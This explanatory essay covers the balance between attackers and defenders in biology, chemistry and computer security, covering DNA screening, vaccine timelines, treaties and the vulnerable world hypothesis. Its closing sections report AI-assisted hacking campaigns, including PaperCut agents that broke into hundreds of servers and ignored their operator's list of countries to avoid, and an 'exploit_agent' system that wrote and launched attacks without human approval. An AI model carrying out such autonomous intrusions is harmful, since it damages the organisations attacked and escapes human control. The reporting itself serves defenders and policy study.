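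The software model leaves out some problems for defenders. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although many users may not have installed the fix. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, while Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favour cyber defence.

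The model is at most suggestive for biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks for future work, and it is unclear what it would mean for a defender to cover every possible agent and every place someone might release it.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Scientific knowledge can also help both attackers and defenders, so researchers have to decide whether to publish results that someone might misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe compare what each side would gain from publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the result themselves or lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply the research but could not have produced it.

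A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and enough people then work on a solution. A solution must also exist and reach everyone at risk. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Nuclear research does not meet them, because the design of a uranium enrichment centrifuge, for example, may help someone make a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

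Shevlane and Dafoe responded to a dispute about GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse such as mass-produced fake news. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, where openness helps people prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than code.

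Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The crime worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect artificial voices, but companies would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Telling everyone to be more suspicious could also make people distrust true information.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and the difference from software may be smaller than they suggest. Software fixes do not protect the many computers whose owners never install them, and some social fixes are simple. For instance, a company can require staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money.

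Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to decide. Developers who defend releasing an open-weight model by pointing to similar models could ask the same question.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would happen if a highly destructive weapon were easy to make. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal would be enough. A government would struggle to keep the method secret, because scientists elsewhere would discover it, or to confiscate the materials, because glass and metal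 are everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, whether from hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

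The formula for entry points also applies to potential attackers. If 50 people could carry out an attack, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of trying it in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 0.005 percent. If five million people could do it, with the same individual chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 99 percent.

The amount of harm matters as well as the ease of the attack. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

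Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His thought experiment shows what could happen if such a weapon existed, but is not evidence that one is possible. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed even the core tasks with harmless materials, so biological work is still much harder than making the weapon in his example from a battery and glass.

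Bostrom thinks general protection from such weapons would require much stronger global governance and preventive policing, including real-time worldwide surveillance. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to such weapons and warns about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

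### Has technology changed the balance before?

Sceptics argue that even revolutionary technologies have rarely changed the balance between attack and defence for long. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even as armies went from horses and swords to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

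One possible explanation is that most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. Defenders also spend more when their losses rise.

However, deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Machine guns and barbed wire strongly favoured defenders in the First World War, yet the death toll was enormous. The number of deaths also depends on how many people governments are willing to lose before they stop fighting. Online losses can be misleading too, because people choose what to put at risk. Strong encryption made it safe enough to bank and shop on the internet, so losses may hold steady even when defence has improved greatly.

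The historical record is even less informative about small groups with cheap weapons. States did most of the killing in past wars, and they had territory to lose and were usually easy to identify. No small group has killed 100,000 people in one attack since 1945, but if the chance of one doing so had been 1 percent every year, there would still be about a 45 percent chance of no such attack in 80 years. The record also comes mostly from a time when the relevant tools were expensive or did not exist.

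The sceptics are right that cheaper technology alone is not a good reason to expect disaster. A convincing warning must include a reason why defenders could not adapt in time. That reason is easier to give for a weapon that spreads by itself than for one that requires a new effort against each target. Even a temporary advantage for attackers could be disastrous. Yearly death rates in war have sometimes risen about a hundredfold before falling again, and a similar rise in deaths from deliberate epidemics could kill millions before defenders adapted.

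## Why is it hard to defend against a biological or chemical attack?

A germ that spreads from person to person leaves defenders little time to adapt, because it keeps multiplying while they identify it and develop and distribute a vaccine. A chemical agent does not spread this way, but it can kill within minutes. Defences exist against both, though most are slow, incomplete or not yet in place.

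### Five asymmetries

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Aveggio, Patel and colleagues at RAND, identifies five asymmetries between people who might attack with a pathogen and people who have to stop them. Turner explains in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) that four of these favour the attacker: speed, cost, the number of possible threats and the freedom to fail. The fifth, access to tools and knowledge, favours the defender for now.

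The most familiar reason that biological attacks are hard to defend against is speed. A pathogen multiplies by itself after its release, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed in record time, arrived long after the virus had spread around the world.

Defence also costs far more than attack. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and much of that spending has to continue every year even if no one attacks. If an attack cost $500,000 and the defence $5 billion, the defender would spend 10,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the factories and laboratories used for defence also protect people from natural epidemics. It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts,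 and most biological weapons programmes have failed.

Defenders also have to prepare for many threats, while an attacker can choose one and decide when and where to use it. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect people, and engineered variants could add to that number. But most of the known ones do not spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, and some defences, such as air filters, work without anyone having to identify the pathogen.

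An attacker whose experiment or plot fails can try again, whereas a single pathogen that gets past the defences could cause a global catastrophe. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, for example, remained free after their anthrax attacks failed, and they released sarin in 1995. Defenders can sometimes stop an outbreak after it has spread, however. In 2003 health authorities used isolation and quarantine, without a vaccine, to stop SARS, a coronavirus that had reached more than two dozen countries, after about 8,000 cases. SARS was easier to stop than many viruses because people spread it mainly when they were visibly ill.

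Defenders have an advantage because governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better laboratories than most attackers, and can work openly and share results. Turner warns that this could change as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

The asymmetries differ in size and matter at different times, so a count of four against one does not show which side is ahead overall. A pathogen's speed helps attackers only once they have produced and released it, which very few have done so far. The defenders' better access to tools matters most before then. The RAND report's conclusion that biology favours offence is therefore most convincing for what happens after a release.

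### A hundred days of doubling

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. This is the fastest target in general use. Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

A simple formula shows how much can happen in 100 days if nothing slows an outbreak:

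Cases at the end = cases at the start × 2^(days ÷ days per doubling)

If cases double every week, they double about 14.3 times in 100 days, and 100 cases become about 2 million. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

| Doubling time | Time until the vaccine | Cases at the start | Cases when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 days | 100 | about 2 million |
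| 1 week | 50 days | 100 | about 14,000 |
| 2 weeks | 100 days | 100 | about 14,000 |
| 1 week | 100 days | 6 (noticed four weeks earlier) | about 125,000 |

Developing the vaccine twice as fast reduces the total by a factor of about 140. Slowing the outbreak so that it doubles half as often has the same effect, because the total depends only on the number of doublings. Masks and clean air could therefore save as many people as a much faster vaccine, and they could be ready before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

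The formula overstates the growth of a real outbreak in some ways. People avoid each other when they hear of a deadly disease, governments close schools and workplaces, and people who recover are often immune for a time. Weekly doubling for the 11 months that the COVID-19 vaccine took would produce far more cases than there are people on Earth, so growth has to slow at some point.

In other ways the formula is too optimistic. The 100 days end when a vaccine is ready for its first use, and most people would still be waiting for a dose. If manufacture and delivery took another five weeks and cases kept doubling, the total would rise from 2 million to about 64 million. The 100 days also start only when someone recognises the threat, and by then there may be many more than 100 cases. The formula gives the number of cases, and the number of deaths would depend on how deadly the disease was.

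### Finding an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have unusual symptoms. This fails if people infect others long before they feel ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines what the United States would need to defend against such a "silent" pathogen. It proposes metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Each day, laboratories would read 145 billion short fragments from the toilet waste of aircraft at ten major international airports, and 16 million longer fragments from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers, or 1,600 per person.

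These quantities are so large because a new pathogen would make up a tiny share of the material in a sample. Someone would also have to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. A start-up called Radical Numerics has built a model that it says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired report cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

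As of 2026, experts are still asking governments to pay for such systems. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), called on the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics, and in vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures. Funding would not remove every delay, because officials would still have to act on an alarm that may be false. Patel and colleagues assume that the government acts quickly and the public cooperates, so their estimates show what the equipment could achieve under good conditions.

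### Vaccines and drugs

Countermeasures already exist for a few dangerous pathogens. The United States, for example, holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. But no government can afford to stockpile that much for every pathogen, and nobody can stockpile a vaccine for a virus that does not exist yet.

How much this matters depends on what attackers could make. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an essay by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, shares the view that AI tools can alter existing viruses but not invent entirely new ones. It concludes that defence depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses.

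This argument is useful to governments because preparing for known virus families would be worthwhile even if no attack came. However, according to the essay, an altered virus might escape existing drugs. A stockpile of one product could then be useless, but a factory that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would still be valuable. Testing would still be slow, because doctors need evidence that a vaccine is safe before they give it to healthy people.

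### Clean air and protective equipment

Physical defences can protect people while they wait for a vaccine. Patel and colleagues recommend that the United States stockpile enough elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters, for all essential workers. The masks should also filter the air the wearer breathes out. Under their plan, every vital workplace would have equipment that cleans the air at a rate of 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour, which removes as many germs as replacing all the air in the room two and a half times every hour.

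In a room where ventilation already changed the air once an hour, adding the equivalent of 2.5 more changes an hour would lower the concentration of germs to about 29 percent of its previous level (1 ÷ 3.5). If infections fell in proportion, a person who would have infected three others in that room would infect fewer than one on average, and an outbreak there would shrink. The benefit would be smaller for people who stand close together, and the equipment would not prevent infections at home.

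These defences work against almost any airborne pathogen, and altering a virus to escape a vaccine does not help it get through a filter. But the recommended stockpile would protect essential workers, so many other people would have to stay at home. The stockpile would also have to exist before the attack, because factories could not make enough masks in the first weeks.

The hardest scenario Patel and colleagues consider is a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. Staying away from other people would then help only a little. They examine suits that cover the whole body and shelters that pump in filtered air, so that air leaks out through any gaps rather than in. They think such protection is plausible, but they mainly recommend building and testing prototypes and answering basic questions about how well the equipment works.

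### Screening orders for DNA

Synthesis screening aims to stop an attack before anyone has a pathogen. Many laboratories buy custom DNA and RNA from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company that screens compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. The order is one of the few points where a person turning a computer design into a physical substance must rely on someone else.

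Screening was voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House in 2024 required anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screened, but a presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules.

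The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as much stricter than the 2024 rules. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) Researchers with federal life sciences money must buy only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Except for limited offline use, these machines must not run a job unless approved software has authorised it.

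The new policy also has penalties, which the earlier one lacked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Screening can still miss some dangerous orders, which is one reason NIST will test both the software and the suppliers.

The main legal gap is that the policy does not bind private buyers who take no federal research money. Suppliers who serve both these buyers and federally funded ones may screen everyone, but those who serve only private customers have little reason to pay for it. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market and recommends merging two bipartisan bills. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according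 to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA makers have a commercial reason to support a law, since companies that screen now compete with others that skip the expense.

A national law would also not cover foreign suppliers. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of US–China talks on AI. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that access to the American market could push foreign companies to screen without a treaty. That incentive will be weaker if American rules continue to cover only federally funded buyers. Hopkins also notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

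The funder Sentinel Bio set out its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through, and to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Even if these targets were met, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both orders and customers, so screening would make an attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

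### The weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors to check whether they comply. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention while Biopreparat expanded its secret work.

Inspections would be difficult even if governments agreed to them, because a vaccine laboratory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. Anthropic had similar difficulty judging its five biology cases. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* adds that the convention predates current AI and is not well suited to the new problems.

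The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because countries have to declare certain chemicals and factories, and an international organisation sends inspectors. By July 2023, the organisation had confirmed that member countries had destroyed every stockpile they declared. The convention has not prevented the use of undeclared weapons, including the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

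Both treaties apply to states, which have to pass their own laws against private groups. The treaties still reduce the danger from such groups indirectly, because if fewer states make these weapons, fewer people learn how to make them and there are fewer stocks to steal.

### Finding out who did it

Biological attacks are hard to trace, which weakens any threat of punishment. Investigators first have to establish that an outbreak was deliberate, and a disease that appears without warning may look natural. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

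In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI did not name its suspect, a government scientist, until 2008. The US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. In some respects this attack was easier to investigate than others might be, because the letters left no doubt that it was deliberate.

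The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says methods have improved since then, but the United States is "still not fully ready" to determine who is responsible for the next attack. It warns that AI could help someone design an agent that evades existing methods, but also expects AI to help investigators. Better attribution would have the most effect on states and on groups that want to survive.

### Mirror bacteria

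Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of a biological threat with no known adequate defence. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape much of the immune response in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species. The scientists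 doubted that any countermeasure could protect whole ecosystems, even if drugs helped some patients.

They recommended that laboratories not try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless strong new evidence shows that it would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the molecules may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce.

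Prevention is more realistic for mirror bacteria than for most biological threats. The scientists thought that creating one was probably at least a decade away and would take a major research effort, so only a small number of laboratories would have to refrain from the work. They reasoned from known biology because nobody can safely test their warning, and a mirror bacterium might grow poorly outside a laboratory. But if they are right, a release could be impossible to reverse, and society would lose little by not creating the bacterium. This approach would not work for a pathogen that already exists in nature or in many freezers.

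### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapon harms only the people who come into contact with it, so the amount released and the number of people nearby limit the damage, though it can still be severe. To injure ten times as many people, an attacker has to expose about ten times as many, while an epidemic that doubles every week grows tenfold in 23 days without any further effort.

After a chemical attack, help has to arrive much sooner than in an epidemic. Nerve agents such as sarin can kill within minutes, and ambulance crews need time to reach the scene, recognise the cause and protect themselves. The US government stores antidotes at more than 1,300 places around the country so that most hospitals and emergency crews can get them within about an hour. That could save many people with moderate poisoning, but would be too late for some who received the largest doses.

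The attack on the Tokyo subway also showed that patients can contaminate a hospital and harm its staff. Thousands of people sought treatment, and many of them walked in or came by taxi still wearing contaminated clothing. At one hospital, more than 100 staff reported symptoms. Hospitals can prepare with training, protective equipment and a place to wash patients outside. These measures are cheap compared with a vaccine programme, but a hospital has to maintain them for an event that will probably never happen there.

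Because treatment so often comes late, chemical defence relies more on prevention. Governments control the sale of the most useful ingredients, and treaty inspectors check the factories that handle them. *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (Clarke, 1999) describes how the Tokyo attack and Iraq's use of chemical weapons led the White House to rethink its defences, which resulted in a national programme against biological weapons, launched in 1998.

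It is unclear whether AI will make these attacks easier or harder to defend against. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response, but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. Their paper, *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, draws on five workshops to set out questions for research and does not estimate which effect will be larger.

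### Combining weak defences

None of these defences is reliable enough to depend on alone, so RAND has proposed a layered strategy. Its August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, recommends nine measures. According to Axios, they are meant to control access to dangerous information, keep attackers from obtaining materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. The strategy addresses pandemics at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. Ten times as severe would mean about 70 million deaths, based on the count of confirmed COVID-19 deaths that Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, gives in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

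Guerra points out that natural diseases have already killed on this scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. This shows that such a pathogen is biologically possible, but it doesn't show how easily someone could make one.

Several layers of defense can together stop most attempts even if each layer is weak. If three layers independently stopped 60, 50 and 40 percent of attempts, only 12 percent would get past all of them (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). But the layers are unlikely to be independent for every attacker. A state with its own laboratories, scientists and equipment needs neither a public chatbot nor a commercial DNA supplier, so it could avoid several layers at once. The calculation is more realistic for a small group that has to buy or borrow most of what it needs.

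In one of RAND's proposals, Guerra would let only verified scientists use the biological datasets with the most potential for misuse. Much biological data is now open to anyone, which helps scientists find new treatments, so the restriction could slow research. Its benefit also depends on choosing the right datasets. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in January where 22 participants worked through similar trade-offs and how each measure might fail.

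RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a way to deter attacks. If a country can find an outbreak quickly, treat the sick and keep essential services running, an attacker can expect to achieve less and has less reason to try. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts this idea at the centre of its strategy. The strategy covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience.

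Resilience should work best as a deterrent against a state that wants a military or political advantage. It would do less to discourage a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, since even a well-prepared country would suffer deaths. But unlike deterrence by punishment, resilience does not require anyone to identify the attacker. It would also save lives if deterrence failed or the outbreak was natural.

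### Whether synthetic biology favours the defender

Some writers think the pessimism about biological defence is mistaken. In *The Defender's Advantage*, the commentator aghuff argues that synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and genetic material, lets defenders work faster than attackers can if governments fund and manage it well. Defenders can work openly and in many places, while an attacker has to succeed at a specific task in secret. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can expand the range of solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity.

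The development of the COVID-19 vaccines supports part of this argument. In January 2020, Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. But American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, because testing and manufacture took most of the year. An AI model that produced the design instantly would have saved two days. In an outbreak that doubles every week, starting vaccination two days earlier would mean about 18 percent fewer cases when vaccination began, a useful but far from decisive reduction.

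Synthetic biology therefore helps defenders most in the stages that were already fast. Its effect on the balance between attackers and defenders will depend on whether it also shortens testing and production, or lets governments prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Turner recommends faster regulatory review and more research on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as rapid diagnostics and air disinfection. aghuff's condition that governments fund and manage the technology well is hard to meet, because they have to maintain stockpiles and surveillance through many years in which nothing seems to happen.

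In October 2026 the United Kingdom announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). A new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million, and £65 million will go to stronger surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens. The lab is meant to use AI to detect threats earlier and to speed up the discovery, development and testing of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million between them, according to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

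The companies are mainly contributing credits for using their models, along with computing power and technical support. Credits can help scientists analyse samples and choose promising vaccine candidates, but they do not pay for clinical trials, factories or stockpiles. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, although it will rely heavily on models from companies whose products are part of the risk it studies. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees the lab as part of a British habit of setting up bodies outside existing departments to deal with AI. Such a body can hire specialists and move quickly, but hospitals, regulators and vaccine makers would still have to act on what it finds.

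## Does AI help attackers or defenders more in computer security?

Defenders have a better chance in computer security than in biology because a software maker can send a fix to every user on the day it is ready, which a vaccine maker cannot do. However, many users install the fix weeks late, and AI helps attackers exploit the delay.

The evidence so far is mixed. AI has clearly sped up attacks on machines that lack the latest fixes, but it has also helped defenders find and repair flaws that people had missed for years. Which side gains more may depend as much on how quickly organisations install fixes as on who has the better model.

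### The race that starts with a fix

When a company fixes a flaw in a program, it publishes a new version. Anyone can compare this with the old version, and the lines that differ tend to point to the flaw. The fix protects people who install it, but attackers can also use it to work out how to attack people who haven't.

AI is well suited to finding n-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers explain that someone looking for an n-day has much less to read than someone looking for a zero-day, who has to search a whole program. Comparing the code before and after an update used to take specialists a lot of time, and attackers now use AI to do it.

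Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, compares the speed of attackers and defenders using the mean time from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. A negative number means that, on average, the attack came before the fix.

| Period | Mean time from fix to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
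| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The first three figures appear in Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the fourth in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the fifth in its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Some later accounts, including one in The Costa Rica News, give it as "under seven days", which wrongly suggests that users had most of a week to react.

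The average combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix is available, with n-days, which they first exploit afterward. In 2023, 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's sample were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Suppose that in 2025 attackers first exploited seven out of ten flaws 16 days before the fix and the other three 14 days after it. The mean would be minus 7 days, but users would still have had two weeks to install the fixes for the second group. For the first group, even instant patching would not have prevented the earliest attacks, though it would have stopped later ones.

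### How long machines stay open

Defenders have become slower at patching known flaws. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations and looks at flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. The median time to fully patch such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had fully patched only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent the year before.

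Adding the two measures gives a rough estimate of how long systems are exposed. If attacks begin 7 days before a fix is released and patching takes 43 days after it, attackers have about 50 days, up from 33 the year before. Slower patching accounts for 11 of the 17 extra days and earlier attacks for the other 6.

These numbers do not describe what any one organisation faces. One is a mean and the other a median, and they come from different samples. Mandiant starts counting when the fix comes out, while Verizon appears to start when an organisation detects the flaw on its own systems. The first known attack may also hit only one target, long before anyone attacks others.

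The delay seems to come from defenders having more flaws to patch, not from their working less. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at 9 days, while the number of cases to close (each is one listed flaw on one machine) grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government's list, 35 percent of cases were still open, up from 27 percent a year earlier. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11.

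AI is unlikely to explain most of these changes. Of the 70-day fall in the mean time to attack, 58 days had already come by 2023, well before any model could complete one of AISI's expert-level tasks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours, but also that its data predate the latest models. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

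Criminals have also become faster by working together. The median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, a step that does not require AI.

The signs of a change are stronger in 2026. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, within the range of the previous four years. Hindustan Times reports that the monthly average then rose from 8 to 11, with 22 in August. At 11 a month, the full-year total would be about 130, well above the record of 100 set in 2023. Google also found that disclosures of new flaws, and attacks based on them, nearly doubled between January and August.

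### PaperCut: four hours of preparation

On 27 August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing, published a warning about two flaws. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began building an attack with AI. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF* reconstructs what happened. (GreyNoise is a company that runs a network of sensors to study attackers.)

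The attacker had a list of 1,005 possible targets in less than two hours and broke into a real organisation in just under four. It gained full control of that organisation's network a little over two hours later. The next day, hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

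The attacker gained full control of only 12 organisations, or about 3 percent. The attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in, so this figure is not a success rate. The agents took between 5 and 144 minutes to gain full control. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransom or sell the access.

It is also hard to tell how much AI helped. Once someone has written a working attack, a conventional program can use it against hundreds of servers in minutes, so the four hours of preparation are better evidence of AI's contribution than the 26 seconds. However, GreyNoise does not estimate how long a skilled person would have needed to prepare.

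The agents did not fully follow the attacker's instructions either. They had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on it. In at least one case, a web firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches the server, stopped the attack. Any organisation that installed the fix within four days was safe from this campaign. Organisations may have less time in other campaigns, since security researchers used AI to build working attacks on the same flaws within a day of the announcement, according to Hindustan Times.

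### exploit_agent: an attack system without a human operator

On 16 November 2026 Google described a system it calls exploit_agent, which it had found on a server left open to the internet. The system used several language models to study fixes for popular website software, write attacks and launch them without human approval. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said it was the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating all of these stages.

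The server also held programs for use after a break-in and stolen data. Its records suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in Russian suggest a Russian-speaking developer or operator, but they are weak evidence because anyone could have added them.

The finding shows that someone had built such a system and had broken into real organisations, but not that the system carried out the break-ins. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not link the stolen data to any attack the system wrote or say how many organisations were affected. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) adds that much of the attack code that language models produce does not work.

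Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* also recommends the company's own AI security service as the answer. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the claim that a new era has begun, though not to doubt that the server existed.

### PHP: attacks before the fix

In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks on flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. PHP's maintainers had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024 but thought they were too complex for anyone to exploit. OpenAI and the Google-owned company Wiz later found the flaws independently, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. A Wiz researcher said that no human attacker could have used the bug.

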